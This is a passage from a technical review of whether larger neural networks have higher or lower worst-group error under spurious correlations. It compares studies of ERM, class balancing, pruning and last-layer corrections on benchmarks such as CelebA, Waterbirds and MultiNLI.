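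where d is the number of dimensions, R₊ is the combined strength of the core and spurious signals, c is a constant and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If R₊ grows faster than the square root of d, the error goes to zero as the model grows, however small the minority is. With weights and additive terms alone, the error can stay above a fixed level in the same circumstances.

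This result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the two cover different cases. Behnia and colleagues assume that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that the spurious signal is far stronger. Their proof also requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. Under these assumptions, a better loss provably fixes the poor worst-group performance of large models. The theory leaves open the harder case, where gender is easy to see and hair colour is not.

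### Later theory on ordinary training

Upweighting needs group labels, which developers often lack, and theorists have since asked what size does under ERM. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* compares ordinary linear regression with a random-features model that has many more features than training examples. Without any penalty, and with more examples than dimensions, linear regression learns no spurious correlation on average. The large random-features model does learn one, because it behaves like a linear regression with a built-in L2 penalty:

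$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2} \left( \frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p} \right)$$

In this formula, p is the number of random features, n is the number of examples, and the core and spurious parts of the input each have dimension d. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ describe the linear and non-linear parts of the function applied to each feature. Setting the explicit penalty λ to zero removes the second term in the brackets and leaves the first.

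Overparameterisation can therefore create reliance on a spurious feature even without upweighting. But the remaining term does not contain p, so once a model is far past interpolation, making it wider should change nothing. The theory also assumes that the spurious feature adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. On CelebA it probably does add some, because hair colour is often hard to judge, and this may be why small ERM networks failed there too. The paper also measures how strongly the output follows the spurious feature, which is related to worst-group error but not the same.

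In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a case that Sagawa and colleagues had left open, in which the core feature is reliable but complicated. The label depends only on whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, are equal, and neither input alone helps predict it. A third input, the spurious feature, matches the label in all but a small share of the examples. They train a two-layer neural network with the ordinary loss on a fresh batch of data at every step.

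The network learns the spurious input first, and exponentially fast, because a single input is simpler to use than a combination of inputs. It soon classifies the majority examples with a comfortable margin, so their loss becomes small and leaves little training signal for learning the combination. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority, even with enough data to learn the combination if the spurious input were absent.

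The network doesn't memorise its training data here, because it never sees the same batch twice. The theorem holds over a very broad range of widths, which fits the finding that ERM did badly on CelebA at every width. But it requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the combination too, but keeps the spurious feature.

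## The case that larger pretrained models do no worse, and sometimes better

Developers who have no group labels cannot upweight the rare groups, so they typically train with ERM. In 2021, Pham and colleagues studied how model size affects worst-group error under ERM. They found that larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models sometimes did better. They advised developers without group labels to use a larger pretrained model.

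### Varying width and depth

Pham and colleagues compared models of different sizes within several families. They varied depth using ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and VGG, an older type of image network, with 11 or more layers. They varied width using ResNet-18 at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its normal width, and narrowed versions of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. For text, they varied both the width and the depth of BERT. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of all these models and also trained ResNets and BERT models from random parameters.

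Pham and colleagues trained the models until they fitted nearly all the training data. They also reshuffled each dataset into new training, validation and test sets with the same group proportions, and retrained the models to obtain 95% confidence intervals. They added a second CelebA task, predicting whether a person is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute.

| Task | Worst-group error in larger pretrained models | Worst-group error in larger models from a random start |
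|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Falls steadily | Little change |
| MultiNLI | Falls steadily | Little change |
| CelebA, blond hair | Little change | Little change |
| CelebA, lipstick | Little change | Little change |

Larger models therefore did better on two of the four tasks, and only when they were pretrained. On Waterbirds, ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than ResNet-18's, and Pham and colleagues appear to mean percentage points. Depth does not explain all of this difference, since the larger ResNets are also wider.

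Pham and colleagues suggest that pretraining may be the reason larger models improve, but they did not test why it helped on Waterbirds and not on CelebA. One possible reason is that ImageNet has dozens of bird categories and none for hair colour. A larger ResNet may have learned more about birds during pretraining but little more about hair.

### What "no worse" means on CelebA

Pham and colleagues also repeated the CelebA width experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, using ERM instead of upweighting. As the ten-layer ResNet became wider, its worst-group error on blond hair fell slightly and then levelled off near 50%, the error rate of random guessing between the task's two labels.

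This largely agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' own ERM results. It also doesn't contradict their finding that larger models can have higher worst-group error, since they found this only under upweighting. Pham, Chan and colleagues contrast their results with a "popular belief" that overparameterisation raises worst-group error in the workshop version of their paper, *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, but in the full paper they call them complementary to the earlier findings.

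ERM still did much worse than group DRO. Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for ERM of 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI, compared with the 88.3% and 77.7% that group DRO reached in 2019. These results are not directly comparable, because those group DRO models used early stopping.

The gap on CelebA may be larger than this. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 58.4% for ERM, which is very close to the 58.9% worst-group error that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ERM in 2019. Their Waterbirds figure, 39.5%, is also close to the 2019 error of 40.0%. If Pham and colleagues entered errors as accuracies for these two datasets, their ERM model classified only about 42% of blond men correctly. Either way, they recommend group DRO to anyone who has group labels.

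The design also limits what the flat CelebA result can show. The pretrained networks in the width series were never wider than a standard ResNet-18, so they provide little evidence about very wide networks. All the models in a series used the same learning rate and number of epochs. These settings may suit some sizes better than others, which could hide a trend in either direction.

Reshuffling CelebA may have favoured the larger models. A random shuffle, unlike the official split, puts photographs of the same blond man in both the training and test sets. A network that memorised his face could classify him correctly without learning to recognise blond hair on men. LaBonte and colleagues reran the ResNet series in 2024 with their own settings. Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but did not change how it varied with model size.

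### The trend in BERT

The MultiNLI result has independent support. Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes with ERM, for five epochs instead of Pham and colleagues' twenty. They stopped training early and averaged results over five runs.

| Model | Layers × units | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in points |
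|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Tiny | 2 × 128 | 64.9% | 19.3% | 45.6 |
| BERT Mini | 4 × 256 | 72.6% | 40.5% | 32.1 |
| BERT Small | 4 × 512 | 75.9% | 47.4% | 28.5 |
| BERT Medium | 8 × 512 | 79.0% | 55.5% | 23.6 |
| BERT Base | 12 × 768 | 82.6% | 64.1% | 18.5 |

From the smallest model to the largest, average accuracy rose by 18 points and worst-group accuracy by 45. Mini and Small have the same number of layers, so the 6.9-point gain between them comes from width. The further gain of 8.1 points from Small to Medium comes from depth, since those two models have the same width.

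Gee and colleagues also trained the models on versions of MultiNLI with just two of the three labels, which helps to check whether larger models improved on the worst group only because they understand sentences better in general. Without the contradictions, negation words are about equally common under both remaining labels, so they barely help predict the label. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 16 points from Tiny to Base. With only contradiction and neutral examples, where negation was a misleading cue, it rose by 54 points, from 14.1% to 67.8%. Average accuracy rose by similar amounts in both cases, 10 and 13 points. The larger models therefore seem to rely less on negation, in addition to being better at the task.

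Size was not the only influence. TinyBERT₆ and DistilBERT are compressed versions of BERT with 67 million parameters each, but their worst-group accuracies were 72.7% and 58.4%. TinyBERT₆ also beat BERT Base. Gee and colleagues tried to reproduce TinyBERT₆ from Wikipedia text and reached only 54.0%, so they suspect that its developers had already trained the published version on MultiNLI.

The trend also disappeared on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious attribute is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. BERT Tiny had a worst-group accuracy of 54.3%, slightly above BERT Base's 52.2%. Gee and colleagues think BERT Base easily overfits this dataset and that a smaller size acts as regularisation.

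### Learning from a few counterexamples

Larger pretrained models may do better because they can learn an exception from fewer examples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied this with a different cue in MultiNLI. Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are often entailed, so a model can learn to link word overlap with entailment.

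The models were fine-tuned on MultiNLI and then tested on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates to expose models that assume a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. For instance, "The nurse who called the baker left" does not entail "The baker left", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Random guessing is about 50% accurate on HANS.

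| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random start | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa Base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% |

BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. Going from Base to Large improved the HANS score more than ordinary accuracy in both families. But RoBERTa Base beat BERT Large, so the additional text helped more than the additional size.

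To find the source of the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the training data. MultiNLI has 727 pairs that are not entailed even though every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They deleted non-entailed pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. After they deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Deleting the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. RoBERTa Large was only slightly more resistant than the others.

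Pretraining and size therefore helped the models use a small number of training examples to learn that word overlap can mislead. The benefit nearly vanished without those examples.

How many counterexamples a model needs depends on how difficult they are. Tu and colleagues also tested models on PAWS, where a model must tell whether two questions with the same words in a different order mean the same thing. The training data for this task contained 247 counterexamples. Between Base and Large, BERT's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.1%, while RoBERTa's fell from 42.6% to 39.5%, with large differences between runs. When they trained models directly on the two kinds of test example, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but reached only about 90% on PAWS, even with almost 12,000 examples.

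Larger models did no better on CelebA's 1,387 blond men, but larger pretrained models improved on Waterbirds, which has only 240 birds on the wrong background. The number of counterexamples alone therefore cannot explain why size helped on some benchmarks and not on others. This fits the idea that a model can use few counterexamples if it has already learned the relevant features in pretraining, as it may have for birds.

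### Vision transformers and the amount of pretraining data

If so, the benefit of size in image models should depend on the pretraining data. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) varied both size and pretraining data in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* They compared three sizes of vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, with three sizes of Big Transfer (BiT), a version of ResNet. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million).

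Their CelebA task was to recognise grey hair rather than blond hair, with gender again as the spurious attribute. The imbalance was milder than in the standard benchmark. Women made up 20% of the grey-haired people in the training set, whereas men make up 6% of the blond people in the standard benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the small, medium and large model of each family.

| Model | Pretraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA, grey hair |
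|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | 71.7%, 85.5%, 89.3% | 84.6%, 91.5%, 94.0% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-1k | 41.8%, 46.7%, 44.6% | 85.7%, 87.1%, 88.0% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 75.1%, 77.5%, 80.5% | 87.7%, 89.8%, 89.8% |
| BiT | ImageNet-1k | 63.5%, 64.9%, 60.3% | 90.9%, 90.2%, 88.3% |

With the larger pretraining set, the biggest model always beat the smallest. With the smaller set, the gains from size were small or absent, and larger BiT models did worse on grey hair. On Waterbirds, changing the pretraining data mattered much more than changing model size. The large vision transformer gained 45 points from pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

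Some of the smaller differences may not be real, because Ghosal and colleagues report 84.6% for the smallest vision transformer on grey hair in one comparison and 88.6% in another. They also fine-tuned the largest model for 2,000 steps and the two smaller ones for 1,000. Part of the largest model's advantage may come from this longer training, since they found in a separate test that longer fine-tuning improved accuracy on minority groups after average accuracy had stopped rising.

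The BiT results are also hard to reconcile with those of Pham and colleagues, whose larger ResNets did improve on Waterbirds after pretraining, presumably on the smaller ImageNet. The two groups used different training settings, which may matter as much as size for models pretrained on limited data.

Worst-group accuracy here also depended on the number of counterexamples in the training set. When Ghosal and colleagues removed up to 90% of the 56 waterbirds on land, the smallest BiT model's accuracy on the worst group fell almost to chance, while that of a vision transformer of similar size fell more slowly.

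More recent work with larger models shows no consistent trend. In *$A^2$* (2026), one vision transformer finds the important parts of an image and a second, fixed one represents their content. When the first grew from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters, worst-group accuracy, averaged over several datasets, fell from 76.2% to 73.4%. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), larger versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, did slightly better on a variant of Waterbirds, but only when combined with a method for removing the influence of the background. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* found that increasing size alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.2% on UrbanCars, another image benchmark.

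### Shrinking a network by pruning

Pruning gives another way to vary size. It sets the smallest weights in a network to zero, which reduces the number of working parameters but leaves the width and depth as they were. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA's blond-hair task, apparently with ordinary training, and removed between 30% and 99% of the weights along the way. When they removed 95%, average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. They give the change for each group relative to its original error, which works out as follows:

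| CelebA group | Error, unpruned | Error, 95% pruned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% | +5.3 |
| Blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% | +7.7 |
| Non-blond men | 0.9% | 1.4% | +0.5 |
| Non-blond women | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |

Worst-group error rose by about five points, so the networks misclassified nine or ten more of the 180 blond men in the test set. This supports the view that larger networks do no worse under ordinary training.

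Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare groups to preserve average accuracy. Their main evidence is a 50% relative increase in error on non-blond men, but that increase is only half a percentage point, and non-blond men are one of the two largest groups. In percentage points, error rose most for blond women, followed by blond men. The pruned networks classified both blond men and blond women as blond less often, so the increase in error was tied more to the rare label than to the rare group.

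Mild pruning does not always lower worst-group accuracy. When Gee and colleagues removed 40% of the individual weights in BERT Base, its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 64.1% to 67.3%. Removing 80% lowered it to 40.3%, while average accuracy fell by only eight points.

The pruning method also matters. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) chose which weights to remove by comparing them across the whole network instead of within each layer, and they trained for longer. Their ResNet-18 networks, which predicted all forty CelebA attributes at once, were slightly more accurate with 95% of their weights removed (91.3%, compared with 90.4% unpruned). Bias did not rise significantly until more than 90–95% of the weights were gone.

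However, their main measure of bias can miss errors on blond men. For blond hair and gender, it is the share of women among the people a network labels blond, minus the share of women among the people who really are blond. Hooker and colleagues' unpruned networks misclassified 63% of blond men, but their bias by this measure was only 1.4 percentage points. The networks also labelled about 70 non-blond men as blond, which partly offset the blond men they missed. A pruned network's bias could therefore barely increase by this measure while its worst-group error rose.

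## The case that class balance decides the effect of size

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight during training, while in 2021 Pham and colleagues weighted every example equally. LaBonte and colleagues argued in 2024 that the effect of model size depends on such choices. In their view, larger pretrained models do better on the worst group if fine-tuning balances the classes suitably, and otherwise do no better or even worse. A class is all the examples with the same label, so balancing the classes doesn't require group labels.

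### Where the small groups lie

CelebA has 5.71 non-blond images for every blond one. MultiNLI's three classes are almost exactly equal, so there is nothing to balance.

How class balancing affects a rare group depends on which class contains it. In CelebA, men make up 48% of the non-blond class but only 5.7% of the blond class. Blond men, the one small group, are in the smaller class, so any method that gives the blond class more influence also gives them more influence.

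LaBonte and colleagues compared three such methods. Subsampling, which they call subsetting, keeps all 24,267 blond images and an equal number of randomly chosen non-blond ones. Upsampling keeps every image but draws from the two classes equally often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on each blond image by 5.71. All three raise the blond men's share of the training signal from 0.9% to 2.9%, far short of the 25% that group balancing would give.

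The methods differ in how often they train the network on each image. The figures below are calculated from the group sizes, assuming that training lasts 20 epochs and that each upsampled epoch makes as many draws as there are images in the full training set.

| CelebA | No balancing | Class subsampling | Class upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond images in the data | 138,503 | 24,267 | 138,503 |
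| Non-blond men per blond man in the data | 48 | 8 | 48 |
| Times the network sees each blond image | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Times the network sees each non-blond image | 20 | 20 | 12 |

In Waterbirds, by contrast, one of the two small groups, the 184 landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class, so class subsampling leaves only about 56 of them. LaBonte and colleagues found that subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

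### The collapse under upsampling and upweighting

To compare the methods on CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional image network with 88 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. They trained without early stopping for about three times the usual number of steps for this dataset.

With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training and ended no higher than it did without balancing. Subsampling avoided the collapse and reached 74.1%. ResNets and Swin Transformers, another family of image networks, behaved the same way on CelebA. BERT Base also collapsed under upsampling and upweighting on CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to 1.

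LaBonte and colleagues believe that overfitting causes the collapse. They think the network trains on the same 1,387 blond men so often, or with so much weight on them, that it memorises them instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man. They did not test this explanation separately.

Theory on linear models suggests another cause. In those models, upweighting loses its effect as training goes on, and a class weight of 5.71 shifts an example's margin by only about 1.7 to begin with. If networks behave the same way, long training should bring an upweighted network back to where an unbalanced one ends up, which is roughly what happened. Under both explanations, early stopping should help, and LaBonte and colleagues say that it does when carefully tuned.

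Subsampling probably helped by removing the general bias towards "not blond". When 85% of the training images are non-blond, "not blond" is the safe answer whenever the hair is hard to judge, which leads to more errors on blond people of both sexes. Hooker and colleagues' unpruned networks, for example, misclassified many blond women as well as most blond men. Subsampling did not help by making gender uninformative. The rule "women are blond and men are not" is right for 71% of the images in the balanced CelebA subset, whereas gender alone is useless in the full training set.

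LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise, which they call mixture balancing. It removes examples from the larger class until the ratio falls to a chosen value, such as 3 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class until the classes are balanced. The network trains on more of the larger class than under subsampling and repeats examples from the smaller class less often than under upsampling. This was the best method on Waterbirds, at 81.1%, and on CivilComments, at 77.6%. On CelebA it made the collapse less severe but did not beat subsampling.

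A developer can choose among these methods without group labels. When LaBonte and colleagues selected the method with the highest accuracy on its worst class, they made the same choices as when they used worst-group accuracy.

### What balancing adds to well-tuned training

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) had advised against class subsampling in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. They kept the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so that set needed group labels.

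| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% ± 3.7 | 67.6% ± 1.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% ± 3.3 | 64.9% ± 1.4 |
| Class upsampling | 82.9% ± 2.2 | 68.0% ± 1.9 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% ± 2.3 | 68.9% ± 0.8 |
| Group upsampling | 84.3% ± 1.8 | 69.6% ± 1.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 78.0% ± 0.7 |

The ERM result on CelebA is 32 points above the 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained in 2019 with the same type of network, although they also selected settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy. The main reason is presumably that Idrissi and colleagues searched far more settings. With training tuned this thoroughly, class balancing added at most three points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

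The MultiNLI column gives an idea of how large a difference chance can produce. MultiNLI's three classes have 68,656, 68,897 and 68,622 training pairs, so class subsampling removes only 309 of 206,175. Removing so few can hardly have changed what BERT learned, yet worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points lower with class subsampling than with ERM. The random search and the variation between runs must account for nearly all of that gap.

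Idrissi and colleagues suggest that class subsampling does badly because it may discard the few examples of the worst group. That can happen on Waterbirds, where class subsampling scored three points below ERM, but not on CelebA, where the blond men belong to the smaller class and subsampling keeps them all. LaBonte and colleagues' explanation, based on which class contains the small group, fits the results on both datasets. It fits CivilComments less well, because class subsampling scored ten points below ERM there in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, although the larger class has no small group to lose.

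Idrissi and colleagues saw the collapse on real benchmarks as well as in synthetic data with a linear classifier, although LaBonte and colleagues write that they saw it only in the synthetic data. On the real benchmarks, class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO peaked early and then declined, while group subsampling stayed steadier. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by 12 points for group upsampling and 1.5 for group subsampling.

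They also explain why upsampling works at first. Early in training it resembles subsampling, because the network has not yet seen most of the larger classes or groups. After k random draws from N examples, the expected number of different examples it has seen is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

They estimate that the network has seen 44% of the large CelebA groups after three epochs of group upsampling. However, if each group supplies a quarter of the draws, their formula gives about 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. The resemblance therefore fades quickly, and by the end of the first epoch the network has seen each blond man about 29 times.

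Group balancing helped little on MultiNLI, where only group DRO brought a large gain. Idrissi and colleagues point out that few hypotheses contain a negation word, so BERT has to learn other features. Subsampling to equalize the groups leaves just 9,126 training pairs, and the loss of data cancels most of the benefit.

Without group labels for tuning, class balance matters more. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a network with ERM and then retrains its final layer on balanced classes, using no group labels at any stage. The method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 69.6%. On MultiNLI, which has no class imbalance to correct, it lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 65.4%.

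### Varying size with the classes balanced

For their main experiment, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, with 3.4 to 88 million parameters, on CelebA and Waterbirds. They also fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, the same ones Gee and colleagues used, on MultiNLI and CivilComments. They ran each model with three random seeds, and repeated the ResNet series of Pham and colleagues with their own settings.

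| Models and dataset | Without class balancing | With suitable class balancing |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2, CelebA | Flat or falling | Rises with size |
| ConvNeXt-V2, Waterbirds | Flat or falling | Rises with size |
| ResNet, CelebA | Flat | Flat, at a much higher level |
| ResNet, Waterbirds | Less favourable | Rises with size |
| BERT, CivilComments | Falls most | Rises, then dips slightly |
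| BERT, MultiNLI | Rises steeply (classes already equal) | Not applicable |

The largest gain in worst-group accuracy was 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among models that did not. Average accuracy rose with size whether or not the classes were balanced. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice that a larger model trained without class balancing had not improved on the worst group.

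These results help reconcile the earlier studies. LaBonte and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2020 width experiment as training on unbalanced classes. Its group weights also made blond and non-blond images count equally, so the classes were balanced by upweighting, one of the two methods that LaBonte and colleagues saw collapse. When Sagawa and colleagues switched to subsampling, larger networks did better. In both studies, larger networks could benefit from subsampling, and neither study found a reliable benefit from upweighting in large networks.

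The 2020 experiment left open whether balanced groups or balanced classes made the difference. The ConvNeXt-V2 results show that balancing the classes can be enough to produce a rising trend on CelebA, even though blond men remain under 3% of the subset. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance groups lowers the worst-group error of certain linear classifiers when the data have heavy tails. Nobody seems to have repeated the original width experiment with class subsampling, which would answer the question directly.

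The ResNet results are the main problem for the claim that class balance decides the effect of size. With balanced classes, larger ResNets did about as well as smaller ones on CelebA, so class balance does not guarantee that a larger model will do better. It is not strictly necessary either, since Pham and colleagues' larger ResNets improved on Waterbirds without it. LaBonte and colleagues do not explain why ConvNeXt-V2 and ResNet differ on CelebA. The two families differ in architecture and pretraining, so either could be responsible.

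The steep rise on MultiNLI is also weak evidence for the claim. The dataset's classes are already equal in size, so LaBonte and colleagues had no unbalanced version to compare it with. The trend is consistent with their view, but it would look the same if larger BERT models were simply better at sentence comprehension.

LaBonte and colleagues do not separate the effects of width and depth either. They discuss only overall size, although the three smallest ConvNeXt-V2 models differ only in width, and Swin Tiny and Swin Small differ only in depth.

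### Does BERT fit all of MultiNLI?

LaBonte and colleagues conclude that BERT does not interpolate MultiNLI at any size, and that not interpolating greatly improves robustness in larger models. But in 2019, Sagawa and colleagues' BERT Base reached 99.9% training accuracy on the same sentence pairs.

| BERT Base on MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | LaBonte and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
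| Epochs | 20 | 20 |
| Examples per training step | 32 | 32 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.0001 |
| Reported fit to the training data | 99.9% accuracy | Loss of roughly 0.01 |

Most of the disagreement comes from how interpolation is defined. LaBonte and colleagues count a model as interpolating only if it reaches 100% training accuracy. The 2019 model would also fail that test, because at 99.9% accuracy it still gets about 200 pairs wrong. The learning rate in 2024 was half the 2019 rate, which may have made the model fit the training data slightly less closely. Training length does not explain the disagreement, since both teams trained for about 129,000 steps.

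The reported loss limits how far the 2024 model can have been from a perfect fit. When a model misclassifies an example, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, or 0.69. If the average loss is 0.01, the share of errors can be at most

$$\frac{0.01}{0.69} \approx 1.4\%$$

BERT Base therefore had a training accuracy of about 98.6% or higher. The two teams had very similar models, but one said its model fit the data almost perfectly and the other said its model did not interpolate.

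Whether a network reaches a threshold of exactly 100% can also depend on the random seed. On CelebA, the same unbalanced network reached it with some seeds but not others.

Results from 2019 weaken the claim that large language models do well on the worst group because they do not interpolate. BERT Base had fitted only 91.5% of the training pairs after three epochs, and fitting the rest by epoch 20 lowered its worst-group accuracy by just 0.3 points. The 40-point gain among non-interpolating models probably comes mostly from the smallest BERT models, which do badly on the task as a whole. Gee and colleagues measured a similar rise across the same five sizes.

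### Limiting the update instead of the model

A developer can limit how much fine-tuning changes a large model, so the model need not use all its capacity in the process. If the capacity to memorise the rare group causes the harm, limiting those changes might help even in a large network.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested a restriction of this kind on the final layer. Their method, MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), first trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and then freezes it. On the other 20%, it gives each example a weight that grows with the probability p the network failed to assign to the correct label:

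$$\mu_i \propto e^{\gamma p_i}$$

Here γ sets how strongly the weights favour difficult examples. The method then finds the k directions along which the network's internal features vary most among the weighted examples, and learns a correction that uses only those directions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

Here, f(x) is the original output, e(x) is the list of features entering the final layer, V_k holds the k directions, and A holds the numbers to be learned. On CelebA they tried values of k from 2 to 52, so the correction had at most 104 learned numbers, compared with 4,096 weights in the final layer of a ResNet-50.

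Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 69.7% on MultiNLI. Gourabathina and colleagues also compared the restricted correction with a version that could change the whole final layer. The restricted version did better on all five datasets, including CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, for instance, it reached 90.1%, against 82.0% for the unrestricted version. So how freely the correction can change the final layer affects worst-group accuracy even when the network's size is fixed.

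However, a small update is not enough by itself. When Gourabathina and colleagues kept the number of directions the same but chose them at random, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 64.7%, below the 69.1% of plain ERM. Accuracy was 76.6% when they used the directions of greatest variation in the unweighted data. Most of MARLA's gain depends on finding the directions along which the network makes its errors. They ran this control on four datasets, but not on CelebA or MultiNLI. They also restricted the update only in the final layer, so their results do not show what would happen if a developer restricted it in every layer.

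They repeated the experiment with larger networks, which gives a new test of the trend with size:

| Dataset and model | ERM, average accuracy | ERM, worst group | MARLA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 57.6% | 82.8% |
| CelebA, ResNet-101 | 95.5% | 48.9% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 95.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% |
| MultiNLI, BERT Base | 81.0% | 66.4% | 69.7% |
| MultiNLI, BERT Large | 84.4% | 73.0% | 74.3% |

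Under ERM, the larger models did worse on CelebA, which has uneven classes, and better on MultiNLI, which has equal ones, as LaBonte and colleagues would predict. The three ResNets differ only in depth, and the 101-layer model misclassified about 16 more of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set than the 50-layer model did. Worst-group accuracy also fell with size on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with very uneven classes, from 41.7% to 24.6%. On Waterbirds, whose classes are uneven too, it rose slightly, from 69.1% to 72.2%, but the ResNet-50 result varied by almost five points between runs.

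MARLA, which restricts the final-layer update, helped at every size in the table. On CelebA, however, its accuracy on the worst group, blond men, still fell by almost ten points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, about as much as under ERM.

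## Whether the fault lies in the learned features or in the final layer

MARLA changes only the final layer of a trained network, yet it greatly raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The frozen layers must have held more information about blond hair on men than the original final layer used. If a large network has learned to recognise blond hair but its final layer relies on gender, its high worst-group error is weak evidence of how model size affects learning.

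### Features and the final layer

All the layers of a classifier except the last turn an input x into a list of numbers e(x), called features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them and BERT Base 768. The final layer is linear. On a task with two labels, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and predicts "blond" if the score is above zero:

$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

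Suppose a network has only two features. The hair feature h is 1 for blond hair and −1 for any other colour, and the gender feature g is 1 for women and −1 for men. After training, the network's score is 2h + 1.5g − 1.

| Person | Score with a gender weight of 1.5 | Score with a gender weight of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 2.5 | 1 |
| Non-blond woman | −1.5 | −3 |
| Non-blond man | −4.5 | −3 |
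| Blond man | −0.5 | 1 |

The trained network misclassifies only the blond man, although its hair feature correctly indicates that he is blond. Setting the gender weight to zero corrects the mistake, as does lowering the threshold for men from 0 to, say, −2.5. Neither correction changes the features, but both require the hair feature to be higher for blond men than for other men. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on both the features and the final layer before such a correction, but mostly on the features after it.

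### Correcting large models after training

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, tried both corrections on overparameterised networks trained with ERM. For the first, they froze the features and trained a new final layer, for example on data from which they had removed part of the dominant groups. For the second, they kept the whole network and gave each value of the spurious attribute its own threshold, chosen on a validation set:

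$$\text{predict "blond" if } s(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

The scores of different groups were shifted relative to each other by a consistent amount, as in the example above. Both corrections did about as well as methods that change the training, and with them, larger models could have lower worst-group error.

This is the most direct evidence on size in this dispute, because Menon and colleagues varied model size and corrected the models in the same study. But they limit the claim to "certain settings".

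Unlike refitting, thresholds require the gender of each person in a test photograph, which is not normally available to the classifier in this benchmark. If some non-blond men score higher than some blond men, no threshold for men can classify them all correctly.

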